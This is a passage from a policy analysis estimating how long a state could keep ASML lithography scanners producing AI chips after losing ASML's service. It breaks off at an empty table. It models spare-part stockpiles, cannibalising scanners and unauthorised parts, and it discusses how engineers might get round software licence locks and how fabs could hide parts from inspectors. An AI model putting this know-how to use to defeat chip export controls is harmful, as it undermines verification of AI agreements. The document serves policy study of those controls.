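The laser also needs fresh gas. Cymer's XLR lasers can go 2 billion pulses between refills, according to the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor. In a busy fab, that means a refill about every two weeks. But ASML doesn't make the gas, so ASML's withdrawal would not by itself cut off the supply.

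Spare parts matter more. Suppose that a scanner stops when its laser is due for a service and the fab has no parts left, and that the due dates fall evenly across the fleet. If M is the number of months between services and n is the number of spare sets of laser parts per scanner, then:

average remaining run = (n + ½) × M

With eight months between services, the average scanner would run for four months with no spares, 12 months with one set and 20 months with two. With a year between services, the averages would be six, 18 and 30 months. Lasers might last longer than this, because a cautious vendor schedules a service before parts are likely to fail. But a scanner might stop sooner if something else broke. 虎嗅网 reports that the lenses and the stage that carries the wafer also need spare parts at regular intervals, but ASML does not seem to publish them.

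Chinese fabs may already be stockpiling spare parts. The market research firm TrendForce expected them to do so if the MATCH Act became law (*U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance*, 2026). A withdrawing state might also seize some of ASML's own stock. Some of it is probably already in the country, because ASML keeps spare parts close to its customers' machines and meets more than 99% of requests within 24 hours.

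Some failures would make the scanner less accurate without stopping it. As optics get dirty and sensors drift, overlay gets worse, and the fab produces more defective chips while the scanner appears to run normally. Multi-patterning would be affected first because its exposures have to line up so closely. A scanner that had become too inaccurate for AI chips could still print coarser layers, or simpler chips for cars and appliances. People who predict that unserviced scanners will become "inoperable" rarely specify whether they mean that the scanners will stop or that they will become too inaccurate.

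### Why EUV scanners would fail sooner

The droplet generator in an EUV light source, which supplies the tin that the laser hits, wears out in weeks. It lasted about 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 hours by 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). A thousand hours is about six weeks of continuous running.

The collector mirror, which gathers the light, sits so close to the hot tin that some of the metal settles on it. Where the tin is more than a few nanometres thick, the mirror reflects almost nothing, according to *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020). Hydrogen in the chamber removes some of the tin while the source is running, but engineers eventually have to swap the whole collector module and clean the old one outside the machine. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination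 on mirrors* (2018) calls the collector an "expensive consumable".

ASML's Matthew Graham reported at a 2021 conference that a collector mirror lost 10% of its reflectivity after 200 billion pulses, according to Chen's notes, *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. That is about 46 days of continuous use. If the loss continued at the same rate for a year, the mirror would reflect about 44% as much light as when it was new, and each exposure would take more than twice as long. The droplet generator would probably have failed well before then.

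These figures are several years old, and the parts have probably improved. But EUV scanners have needed a lot of maintenance even with ASML's full support. They were available about 75% of the time in 2019, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, and Chen recorded a range of 75% to 95% for mid-2021. ASML's newest EUV model, which has a higher numerical aperture, reached 84% in July 2026 (van Gerven 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*), and ASML's target for the end of the year was 90%. Comparable figures for whole immersion scanners are hard to find.

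Bloomberg's sources said in 2024 that EUV scanners "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, and this claim is therefore believable. A fab with no stock of droplet generators or clean collectors might lose the use of its EUV scanners within two or three months. Withholding service is thus a much stronger threat against Taiwan or South Korea, which use EUV scanners, than against China, which relies on immersion scanners.

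### Repairs that need an expert

A state can buy parts for scheduled maintenance in advance, but unexpected faults are harder to prepare for. ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed in July 2024 that some of them still worked inside Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce. When the engineers on site can't solve a problem, they call in a specialist.

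The pandemic gave some idea of what happens when ASML's specialists can't travel to a fab. Michiel Haverkorn Van Rijsewijk, ASML's director of customer support, told Microsoft that a specialist usually takes 24 to 48 hours to reach a fab on the other side of the world. When travel stopped, the specialists guided the fab's engineers remotely, using Microsoft's mixed-reality headsets. Without that help, he said, customers would have faced "days if not weeks" of delay and downtime. Microsoft published the interview to promote its headsets, but the estimate is plausible.

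The estimate is also for a much milder situation. During the pandemic, ASML's local engineers were still working, spare parts were still arriving, and everybody expected the specialists to return. After a withdrawal, a fault that once stopped a scanner for two days might keep it out of production until local engineers found the cause themselves. They would probably solve many such faults, but nobody outside ASML has the data to estimate what share of stoppages needs its specialists.

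### Whether a scanner needs new software

A scanner that stopped receiving software updates would probably keep printing, because software doesn't wear out. Nobody appears to have reported a scanner stopping because it missed an update. The effects of missing one would depend on what the update was for.

Many updates improve a working machine, for example by making it faster or correcting overlay more precisely. A fab without them would fall behind its competitors, but it could keep making the chips it already makes. Other updates fix faults. If a fault is rare, the fab can tolerate it or work around it, as it presumably did before the fix existed. Security patches would matter less to a scanner that the state had disconnected from outside networks.

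Software updates matter more when a machine's parts or the fab's production process change. A newer version of a spare part may need newer software to control it, so a state would benefit from stocking parts that match the software it has. 虎嗅网 also notes that the software needs updates as a fab adjusts its production process. A state that spent a year making one AI chip on a process it had already mastered would have little need for these updates, but it would have more trouble moving to a finer process.

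Routine recalibration doesn't depend on updates, because most of the programs for it are already on the machine. A missing file would stop a healthy scanner outright only if the file was a licence renewal and ASML had installed a licence lock.

Withholding updates might increase output at first, because fabs would no longer lose production time to installing them. Some of the downtime that AnandTech reported for EUV scanners in 2019 came from ASML's continuing updates to the machines.

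The table sets out what each type of scanner needs and who supplies it. The intervals assume heavy use.

| Item | Interval | Effect of going without it | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion laser chamber and optics | About 7 to 12 months | Laser weakens or fails | Mainly Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton |
| Immersion laser gas | About two weeks | Laser stops | Industrial gas companies |
| EUV droplet generator | More than 1,000 hours in 2019 | No light | ASML |
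| EUV collector mirror | 10% loss in about 46 days in 2021 | Slower exposures, then a stop | ASML |
| Lens and stage parts | Not public | Worse overlay or a sudden stop | ASML and its suppliers, such as Zeiss |
| Calibration | Regular, and after part changes | Worse overlay | Fab engineers for routine work; ASML for core modules |
| Software updates | No fixed interval | Unfixed faults; trouble with newer parts | ASML |

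A service ban might not cover the laser, because some laser suppliers are independent of ASML. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, finds the bill too vague to settle whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers for scanners that ASML was barred from servicing. Service denial would work against a withdrawing state only if Japan, where Gigaphoton is based, took part along with the Netherlands. RSLaser, a Chinese company, might also be able to supply a substitute.

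### What happened when American toolmakers left Chinese fabs

ASML has never stopped servicing a whole country's scanners, but American companies have withdrawn service from Chinese fabs. These companies make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers a scanner prints.

The first case was Fujian Jinhua, a new memory-chip maker. In 2018 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies, and its American suppliers withdrew. Jinhua "nearly went out of business", according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House official who worked on export controls.

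Jinhua was still preparing for mass production. A fab at that stage needs its suppliers' engineers to install machines and get them working together, and it has no established production to fall back on. Jinhua had also lost the right to buy more American equipment, so its near-collapse can't be attributed to the loss of servicing alone. The case is most relevant to fabs that a withdrawing state is still building. Service denial could halt those almost at once, even if the state's existing fabs kept running.

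The second withdrawal was much broader. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs. PC Gamer's *New US sanctions see semiconductor suppliers halt business with China*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the American toolmaker Lam Research began pulling out its support staff and that ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. ASML's other employees could continue serving them. McGuire testified that American companies stopped all on-site and virtual maintenance at the fabs covered by the rule.

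YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, was one of the companies affected. Unlike Jinhua, it already had chips in mass production, and it survived. In November 2025, three years after the rule, McGuire still counted YMTC among China's four largest chipmakers. It had been among the top 30 customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024, though that period includes nine months before the rule. One can't tell from YMTC's survival how much output it lost or how many of its American machines broke down.

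SMIC South, which runs China's largest 7-nanometre production line, is the closest case to an AI chip breakout. It lost American equipment and support but kept operating, added capacity and improved its yields. McGuire attributes this partly to the tools and maintenance it still got from US allies, including the Netherlands and Japan.

These cases count against the idea that a working fab must close within a year of losing its toolmakers' engineers. They are weaker evidence about scanners, because the fabs could replace some of what they had lost. McGuire cites a congressional finding that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms couldn't sell to. Their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. A fab that can't get an American etching machine repaired may be able to buy a Japanese or Chinese one. If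 ASML and the Japanese scanner makers withdrew together, a fab could turn only to China's own scanners, which are few and new to production.

### Where the one-year estimate comes from

The best-known estimate is that unserviced machines would last one year. An early version appeared on 29 August 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's licences to service machines in China lapse at the end of the year. Bloomberg added that losing this support could make "at least some" of the machines inoperable "as soon as next year", but gave no source or calculation for the timing.

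The prediction was never tested, because ASML kept servicing the machines. McGuire testified in November 2025 that allied companies still had staff at advanced fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei. Congress may now test it through the MATCH Act. According to 虎嗅网, Congress might attach the act to the defence bill, which is likely to come to a vote around mid-December 2026.

By 2026 the estimate had gone from "at least some" machines to all those covered by a service ban, which now included Japanese etching and deposition tools as well as scanners. ChinaTalk reports that "some experts", whom it doesn't name, expect all these machines to be inoperable within a year.

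McGuire, a named expert, testified that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML, and later predicted, more mildly, that restrictions on servicing would probably cause China's advanced chip production to "degrade". McGuire gave no timescale and was urging Congress to restrict servicing. The milder claim is easier to support.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees. He argued at a forum in Silicon Valley that the machines would not stop if ASML's engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over the repairs, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). ASML has a financial stake in the matter, since Bank of America estimated that a complete ban on selling and servicing immersion scanners in China would cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%.

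A few months earlier, ASML had stressed that nobody could repair an EUV scanner without its help, when it had to show that none could be running secretly in China. The two positions can both be true because EUV scanners need much more maintenance than immersion scanners, but each also suited ASML's interests at the time.

Independent analysts mostly expect a slow decline. TrendForce thinks that restrictions on a single type of equipment "may not immediately halt existing production lines", and predicts higher costs and slower expansion. ChinaTalk expects Chinese fabs to keep going for a while because most of the engineers who service the machines are local and would stay, but it considers parts a harder problem. It thinks that if the scanners failed, advanced chipmaking in China could end for some years.

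Cymer's maintenance schedules suggest one way to reconcile these views. In a busy fab, almost every immersion laser comes due for service within a year. If the fab had no spare parts and nobody to fit them, most of its scanners might well be out of production, or too inaccurate for AI chips, by the end of that year. The one-year estimate is reasonable for a fab that loses ASML's support without warning, but too short for one with trained engineers and one or two sets of spare laser parts for each scanner, unless other parts fail first.

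A state planning a breakout would try to be in the second position, and it could buy the spares while ASML was still selling them. The parties to an agreement could make this harder by limiting how many laser modules and other critical parts each fab may hold and having inspectors count them. Compliant fabs would lose little as long as ASML kept delivering parts within a day. With eight months between laser services, a limit of one spare set for every four scanners would cut the average run after withdrawal to about six months, from 20 months with two sets per scanner.

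## China's ability to maintain and modify its ASML machines

Chinese fabs would be better prepared to lose ASML's support than fabs that had no warning. Many of the engineers who service their ASML scanners are Chinese, and the fabs have had years to buy spare parts. In 2025, some fabs reportedly fitted better components to their scanners without ASML's help.

### Engineers who would stay

Field service engineers, who maintain and repair machines inside a customer's fab, would probably be the easiest resource for China to keep. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire theirs directly in China instead of sending Dutch or Japanese staff. Toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. If ASML left, the fabs could hire the same people for the same work at higher pay.

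These engineers already do preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and swap parts. They would lose ASML's support, including specialists who come from the Netherlands for certain jobs and any service software that needs an ASML login. They would probably still fix familiar faults about as quickly as before.

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes the opposite view, arguing that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, that only ASML can provide it, and that China's fleet would degrade significantly within a year without it. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from AEI, another Washington think tank that wants to end the servicing, gives the same interval but says only that ASML "often" provides the maintenance. Six months is close to the seven or eight months between services for older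 immersion lasers, and local engineers must have done a great many of those services. ASML may well be the only company that offers the full service today, but that is partly because it employs the people who can do it.

CNAS argues more persuasively that China has few high-end lithography engineers and would have to divide them between maintaining old machines and developing new ones. During a breakout, though, the government could assign nearly all of them to the old machines and postpone developing new ones.

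ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also expects other technicians to take over maintenance. The Chinese news site Guancha reports him as saying that this has already happened with other toolmakers' equipment and that the fabs have kept running. YMTC and SMIC South survived after American toolmakers left, which is consistent with his account.

Chinese fabs are building their own maintenance teams faster, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026). The article is weak evidence because it names no fabs and gives no numbers, but the fabs have an obvious reason to do this while Congress debates the MATCH Act. The article adds that once fabs can maintain the machines themselves, they would not lose that ability when policy changed. A service ban imposed now for commercial or military reasons could therefore leave a later AI agreement with a weaker deterrent.

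### Spare parts, old and new

Getting spare parts is a bigger problem for Chinese fabs than finding people to service the machines, but the fabs have had time to prepare. According to *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024), the reported Dutch plan of August 2024 to let some of ASML's servicing licences lapse also covered spare parts. The fabs therefore had warning, and because ASML kept servicing their machines, they have had more than two years to act on it.

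Chinese fabs may not have needed to hurry to stockpile parts for some equipment. During a dispute about ASML's sales to a Chinese company with military ties, Judith Huismans, a China expert at RAND Europe, complained that the Dutch government had no control over ASML's export of parts, according to Martindale's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*. Nobody has published an estimate of how many parts Chinese fabs hold.

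Fabs can also buy used parts, some of which come from machines that owners dismantled outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. After a withdrawal, the remaining parties could try to stop this trade, but they would have to track components through brokers in many countries, which is harder than tracking a room-sized machine.

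A state that had run out of both could take parts from its own scanners. This would help with parts that fail unpredictably, such as sensors or motors, because a scanner with one broken part still contains thousands of working ones. It would not help with parts that wear out steadily, because moving a half-worn laser chamber from one scanner to another does not increase the number of exposures the fleet can make.

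Suppose that each scanner suffers f failures a year that the state cannot repair from its stocks, and that each dead scanner supplies parts for d repairs on others. Every d + 1 failures then cost the fleet one scanner, so after t years:

share of scanners still running = e^(−f × t / (d + 1))

ASML does not publish failure rates, so this example assumes an average of f = 0.5 disabling failures per scanner per year. In a fleet of 300, 182 scanners would still be running after one year and 110 after two if no parts were taken from dead scanners. If each dead scanner supplied parts for four repairs, 271 would still be running after one year and 246 after two.

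Borrowing parts works best among identical machines, which helps China because most of its immersion scanners are NXT:1980i machines. Its newer scanners are more accurate and therefore more valuable for making AI chips, but China has far fewer to borrow from.

China could also get parts from makers that ASML has not authorised. ChinaTalk calls such suppliers "rampant" in the chip industry and says they make and sell parts from leaked designs. In peacetime they have to avoid lawsuits and export controls. After a withdrawal, the government could give them the drawings and place the orders itself. They could probably copy brackets, seals, pumps, cables and many circuit boards. Drawings would help much less with parts whose performance depends on how the maker polishes, coats or adjusts them.

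An AI agreement would have to control scanner components at least as strictly as whole scanners, because a withdrawing state already has hundreds of scanners and may need only one component to restart each of them. AEI argues that export controls should concentrate on whole machines first, because buying components separately and assembling a scanner from them is much harder than buying a scanner. That priority makes sense when the aim is to stop a country from acquiring more scanners.

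### Light sources

The laser may be the easiest major component to replace, because it is a separate unit that sends light into the scanner. Cymer and Gigaphoton both make lasers that fit ASML's machines, so a third company presumably could too.

The most likely Chinese supplier of light sources is RSLaser, a company in Beijing. It has supplied them for older machines, but China still lags in this component, and the main difficulty is keeping the power both high and stable, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. A weaker laser would slow the scanner, since each field needs a certain dose of light. An unstable laser would be worse because the dose would vary from field to field, changing the width of the printed lines.

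RSLaser could therefore help keep a fleet running even if its lasers don't yet match Cymer's. Fabs could put RSLaser's lasers on scanners that print coarse layers and save their remaining Cymer and Gigaphoton parts for the layers that need multi-patterning. RSLaser or another company might also find it easier to refurbish worn laser chambers than to build whole lasers, though there is no public account of anyone in China doing this for ASML's immersion scanners.

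### Lenses, stages and sensors

The projection lens is the component China would find hardest to replace. Asia Times lists four Chinese companies that make or support optical systems for the country's scanner makers, but The Next Web reports that the leading Chinese-built scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML. The scanner's builders would have strong reasons to use a Chinese lens if one were good enough, so Chinese lenses probably fall short.

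Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses must have reached China some other way, perhaps inside ASML machines that somebody later took apart. So China may be able to obtain a few lenses but not order hundreds of them.

Fabs should rarely need to replace a whole projection lens. It has no parts that wear out as a laser chamber does, although years of intense ultraviolet light can slowly damage the glass and contamination can dirty it. Smaller optical parts are easier to replace. If a fab does need a whole lens, the best source is probably a scanner that has failed for another reason.

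Wafer stages are harder to maintain because they constantly accelerate and stop. Nikkei Asia reports that ASML buys stage components from outside companies, including the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Used stages are apparently available, and one from a newer model might improve an older scanner. But engineers would have to recalibrate the scanner for the replacement stage before it could print advanced chips.

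Sensors are small, easy to ship and needed in large numbers, so China could stockpile or smuggle them more easily than lenses or stages. Specialised makers could supply some ordinary ones, such as temperature and pressure sensors. The sensors that find alignment marks on the wafer are harder to supply, since overlay, the alignment between chip layers, depends directly on them.

### The retrofits of 2025

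In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese fabs had gone beyond replacing parts and had improved the immersion scanners that make their smartphone and AI chips, notably the NXT:1980i. This comes from the opening of the story, as given in OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*.

The fullest retelling, Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), reports that the fabs bought better wafer stages, lenses and sensors abroad on the secondary market and shipped them to China, where third-party engineers installed them. The new parts let the scanners align layers more precisely, which matters most in multi-patterning, and helped the fabs make more AI chips. Tom's Hardware adds control subsystems to the list of parts and says former lithography specialists did some of the installation and calibration.

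ASML could not legally have done this work. It may maintain older scanners in China, but it may not improve their overlay or throughput by more than 1%. According to AEI, scanners in the NXT:1980Fi class print at least 275 wafers an hour. ASML could not raise the output of a machine that prints 275 wafers an hour to 278. ASML told the *Financial Times* that it complies with the law and does not support upgrades beyond the permitted limits.

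The story rests on anonymous sources, though several of them gave matching accounts. None of the retellings specifies how many scanners the fabs upgraded or how much overlay improved. SMIC and Huawei both make 7-nanometre chips on older ASML machines, but Fudzilla notes that it is unclear whether either obtained the full set of parts. The word "lenses" could mean the projection lens, which would be remarkable to replace in a working fab, or smaller optics elsewhere in the machine, which seems more likely. Tom's Hardware says only "optical elements".

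Even with these gaps, the retrofits are the best public evidence that China could maintain its scanners without ASML. Installing a better stage is at least as hard as replacing a broken one with an identical part, and the engineers had to restore the machine's calibration afterwards. But ASML was still maintaining the scanners, foreign sellers were still shipping parts, and a fab could choose when to take each machine out of production. The engineers would lose these advantages after a withdrawal.

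The retrofits would also make it harder to limit each fab's stock of spare parts. Tom's Hardware points out that an ordinary replacement is hard to distinguish from an upgrade, particularly when third parties do the work. A used stage, for example, could be either. Inspectors who counted only the parts ASML delivered would also miss those that came through brokers.

### What the retrofits imply about software

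A scanner's software has to work with a new stage or sensor, so the third-party engineers must have had a way to get the software working with the new parts. The parts may have been genuine ASML components that the existing software accepted, in which case the engineers would have needed only the calibration routines already on the machine. They may have had service passwords or software from former ASML employees. Or they may have changed the control software or replaced some of the electronics that run it, which would fit the mention of control subsystems.

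If the software simply accepted the parts, the retrofits are little evidence of whether the engineers could defeat a licence lock. If the engineers used leaked service tools, they might be able to release a lock the way ASML's technicians would. The retrofits would suggest that they could remove a lock themselves only if they had changed the control software, and no public account establishes that they did.

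The retrofits suggest that ASML's control of the software did not stop others from changing major parts of its machines. ASML may have been unable to prevent the changes, or may never have set up the software to try. No one outside the companies seems to know whether ASML's remote monitoring detected the new parts. If the fabs disconnected the scanners or hid the changes, the monitoring would be less useful to inspectors than ASML's statements about EUV machines imply.

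American regulators seem to think that software limits some of what the older scanners can do. According to AEI, a US rule of December 2024 restricted licences for software that could "jailbreak" DUV machines into configurations useful for multi-patterning. AEI adds that Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to build their own tools for making 7-nanometre chips on the older equipment. But the rule targeted improvements, and a fab without the software would still have a working scanner.

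### The story of a machine broken during disassembly

Two months before the retrofit story, on 19 October 2025, Brandon Weichert, an editor at the American magazine *The National Interest*, posted on X that a Chinese company had asked ASML to repair a broken DUV machine. According to Weichert, ASML's technicians found that the company had taken the machine apart and damaged it while putting it back together. He thought the company had been trying to learn how to build its own.

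Weichert's article in *The National Interest* attributes the attempted copying to "a source", without saying who that was or how they knew, as a commenter on TechSpot's *Reverse-engineering ASML isn't going great for China* pointed out. The story doesn't name the company, the fab or the machine model. Asia Times repeated it but acknowledged that no other source could verify it. The story may be true, but it is too thinly sourced to support any conclusion about China's skills.

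It would be weak evidence even if it were true. People who take a machine apart to learn how it works know they might damage it, and a team studying one scanner may have had less experience than the engineers who maintain scanners every day.

In the same Asia Times article, a pseudonymous Chinese columnist called Chengwa makes a more useful technical argument. Chengwa writes that if engineers remove a stage without factory calibration, they can destroy an alignment that is hard to restore in the field. Dismantling the scanner can also let in particles, shift the instruments that measure position and lose important reference points. Correcting these problems requires the vendor's software keys and procedures.

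This seems to conflict with the retrofits, in which engineers apparently replaced stages in the field and improved overlay. The *Financial Times* had several sources with knowledge of the work, so its account deserves more weight than a columnist's general warning. But both could be right if the engineers who did the retrofits had the vendor's keys and procedures. China's ability to replace stages would then depend on those keys continuing to work, and ASML could weaken it by changing how its service software grants access, if the fabs installed the change.

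### Repairing a scanner and copying one

Gilli and colleagues make the most careful case that physical access to a scanner has limited value. They accept that engineers who study an EUV machine can learn about its components and some of its design choices. But studying it can't give them the knowledge to integrate its systems, the experience ASML gained through trial and error, ASML's supplier relationships, or the skills to maintain the machine. Without these, they argue, China could not reproduce and operate the technology at "competitive performance and scale".

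This argument is persuasive about copying EUV scanners but applies less well to maintaining immersion scanners. Copying a scanner requires making or buying every part and then getting all of them to work together, whereas engineers maintaining one start with a machine that ASML has already integrated and have to replace only what fails. They can also aim to restore the settings and measurements from when the machine last worked well, a target that the builder of a new machine lacks.

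For China's existing machines, maintenance skill is the weakest part of the argument, because local engineers have serviced them for years. Gilli and colleagues themselves mention reports that former ASML engineers helped a Chinese laboratory build an EUV prototype by studying older machines. CNAS, citing the same reporting, says the prototype will not be commercially viable before 2030. The former employees' knowledge was evidently valuable, but copying the machine was still slow.

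The point about suppliers applies much better here. A Chinese fab can't make a Zeiss lens, however skilled its engineers are, and a company that has bought a handful through intermediaries can't ask Zeiss to investigate a defect or make a matching part. Knowledge of how the machine's systems work together would matter too, but mainly for rare faults in which several of them interact. A local engineer can follow a procedure for changing a sensor, but might spend weeks on an overlay error that appears only when the lens is warm and the stage is moving at full speed.

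A state leaving the agreement also would not need "competitive" performance. It might tolerate scanners that sat idle a third of the time or ruined many wafers, as long as the fab still made enough working chips to matter.

### How long China could keep its scanners running

If China prepared before leaving an agreement, it could probably keep most of its immersion scanners running for one to two years without ASML. This assumes that it has one or two spare sets of laser parts per scanner, that most of the local engineers stay, and that there is no software lock they can't remove. The number of scanners accurate enough for multi-patterning would fall faster. After two years, the number still running would depend a good deal on whether RSLaser or someone else could supply lasers, and on how many scanners the fabs had stripped for stages and optics.

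If China had no stockpile of spare parts, its ASML machines would start to decline within months, and borrowing parts would do little to slow this. China has had so much warning that it is unlikely to lack a stockpile, unless an agreement had already forced its fabs to give up their spares.

Another state with immersion scanners would usually find it harder than China to maintain and modify them. A country with one or two fabs would have fewer machines to take parts from, fewer engineers who had seen any given fault, and no domestic laser or scanner industry. It could try to buy help from China, which by then might have the parts makers and an interest in selling.

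An EUV fleet would be far harder still to maintain. At the 1,000-hour lifetime reported in 2019, a busy EUV scanner would need seven to nine droplet generators a year, whereas an immersion scanner needs one or two sets of laser parts. A state could not stockpile years of parts without ASML noticing the orders. It also could not rely on taking parts from other machines, since droplet generators and collector mirrors wear out on all of them. If ASML can account for every EUV machine, as it says it can, there is almost no second-hand market either.

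A Chinese company is unlikely to replace ASML as a supplier soon. UBS analysts compared patents for light sources and lasers and found China's technology to be about as mature as ASML's was 15 years before mass production, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Taiwan and South Korea have some of the world's most experienced EUV users, but their engineers would still run out of parts. The United States would be better placed because its government could take over Cymer's American factories.

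## How much chip output would remain

Even if most of China's immersion scanners kept running for a year or two without ASML's support, the fleet would shrink and produce fewer chips. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the drop in output and of how many of the remaining chips could be AI chips.

### A model of a shrinking fleet

Suppose that a state has N scanners when it leaves the agreement, and that each month a share h of those still running develops a fault that nobody can repair. Then:

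scanners left after t months = N × (1 − h)^t

total output over all time = N + N(1 − h) + N(1 − h)² + … = N / h scanner-months

A scanner-month is the work one scanner does in a month. By the time its last machine fails, the fleet has produced as much as it would have in 1/h months with every machine working.

The model makes four assumptions:

- N is 300. @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous lithography engineer, estimates that China has 350 immersion scanners in operation, and Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports a similar number. Using 300 leaves room for machines that fabs have retired or taken apart.
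- h is the same every month.
- No new scanners arrive.
- Each scanner works at full speed and accuracy until it fails.

If 5% of the working scanners fail each month (h = 5%), 162 still work after 12 months and 88 after 24. First-year output is about 77% of normal, because the scanners that fail during the year work for part of it. Over its remaining life, the fleet produces as much as it normally would in 20 months.

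| Monthly loss (h) | Scanners left after 12 months | After 24 months | First-year output | Total output, in months of the full fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 235 | 185 | 90% | 50 |
| 5% | 162 | 88 | 77% | 20 |
| 10% | 85 | 24 | 60% | 10 |
| 20% | 21 | 1 | 39% | 5 |

The 20% row represents the prediction of unnamed experts in ChinaTalk that every machine would be inoperable within a year. Even then, the fleet would produce more than a third of its normal output in that year. CNAS's prediction that the fleet would "significantly degrade" in a year fits a much lower rate, since losing 5% a month would stop 138 scanners in that time. The 2% row is closer to the view of ASML's chief executive, who expects other technicians to take over the repairs.

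### What spares and dead scanners do to the loss rate

The loss rate depends on how often scanners break down and how many of the breakdowns the state can repair. If f is the share of scanners that suffer a disabling fault each month, s is the share of those faults that engineers can fix from stock, and d is the number of further repairs that each dead scanner supplies parts for, then:

h = f × (1 − s) / (1 + d)

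Suppose that 20% of scanners suffer such a fault each month. With no spares and no parts taken from dead scanners, h is 20%. If stocked parts fix half the faults, h falls to 10%, and if each dead scanner also supplies the parts for one repair, it falls to 5%. To keep h at 5%, the fabs would need enough stock for about 276 repairs in the first year. If the stock ran out, h would rise to 10%.

Some parts wear out on a schedule rather than failing at random. With eight months between laser services and two spare sets per scanner, the average scanner runs for 20 months, which gives the same total output as a 5% monthly loss. But worn lasers would not stop any scanner for the first 16 months, and would then stop the whole fleet over the next eight months. Output could therefore start to fall later than the model predicts, and then fall faster. That would weaken deterrence, because the other parties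 need output to fall early.

Falling accuracy, by contrast, would reduce output. If the fleet loses 5% of its scanners each month and the share of good chips also falls by 3% a month, chip output shrinks by nearly 8% a month. Total output would then be under 13 months' worth instead of 20.

New Chinese scanners would eventually stop the fleet from shrinking to zero. If a machines arrive each month and fail at the same monthly rate h as the others, the fleet settles at a/h. In *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, James (2026) reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. At 20 a year and a 5% monthly loss, the fleet would settle at 33 scanners. That probably overstates their contribution, because Bits&Chips doubts that a Chinese immersion scanner can yet print more than a handful of wafers an hour, whereas a commercially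 viable one needs to print about 100. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts commercial 7-nanometre production on Chinese scanners at around 2035. The rest of the calculations exclude Chinese scanners.

### From scanner time to AI chips

AEI calculates that a scanner printing 275 wafers an hour nonstop could make 2.4 million wafer passes a year, or 200,000 a month. No fab gets that much from a machine, so we assume half, or 100,000 passes a month, to allow for repairs, test wafers and waiting.

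The number of immersion exposures per wafer is harder to estimate. A teardown analysis on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki gives inferred counts of four exposures for each of the two tightest wiring layers and three for each of the next two. For a whole 7-nanometre wafer, AEI counts more than 80 lithography steps, of which a dozen or so need two to four exposures each on immersion machines. If every step used an immersion scanner, the total could exceed 100 exposures, but fabs print many of the coarser layers on older machines. The lowest figure is 30 to 34, from *The Fab visualizations*, a website that attributes it only to industry estimates. At an assumed 60 exposures per wafer, one scanner-month prints about 1,670 wafers.

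The next step is chips per wafer. The research group Epoch AI reports that Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer = πD² / 4S − πD / √(2S)

where D is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of a die. For a 300-millimetre wafer, this gives 143 dies. Yield, the share that work, is a closely guarded number. AEI cites yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. Assume 30% for the Ascend, which leaves 43 good dies, or about 20 finished chips after a few losses in packaging.

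On these assumptions, one scanner could print the logic dies for about 33,000 AI chips a month, or 400,000 a year. At that rate, four scanners would be enough for the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026.

Other estimates support this surprising result. AEI estimates that the roughly 90 immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could sustain several million 7-nanometre wafers. The assumptions here are more cautious, giving 1.8 million a year for the same machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity.

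### The share of the fleet that a breakout needs

AI chips also need memory, and memory factories use immersion scanners too. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, head of SemiAnalysis, said that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 61,000 logic wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, or nearly three memory wafers for each logic wafer. If the Ascend also needs three, and each memory wafer takes 30 immersion exposures (the 30 is a guess), memory would need one and a half times as much scanner time as logic.

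The table shows how many scanners an AI programme would need if the government gave it priority access to the fleet, and how long the fleet would take to shrink to that number.

| AI chips a year | Scanners for logic | Scanners for logic and memory | Share of 300 | Months until the fleet is too small, h = 5% | Months, h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
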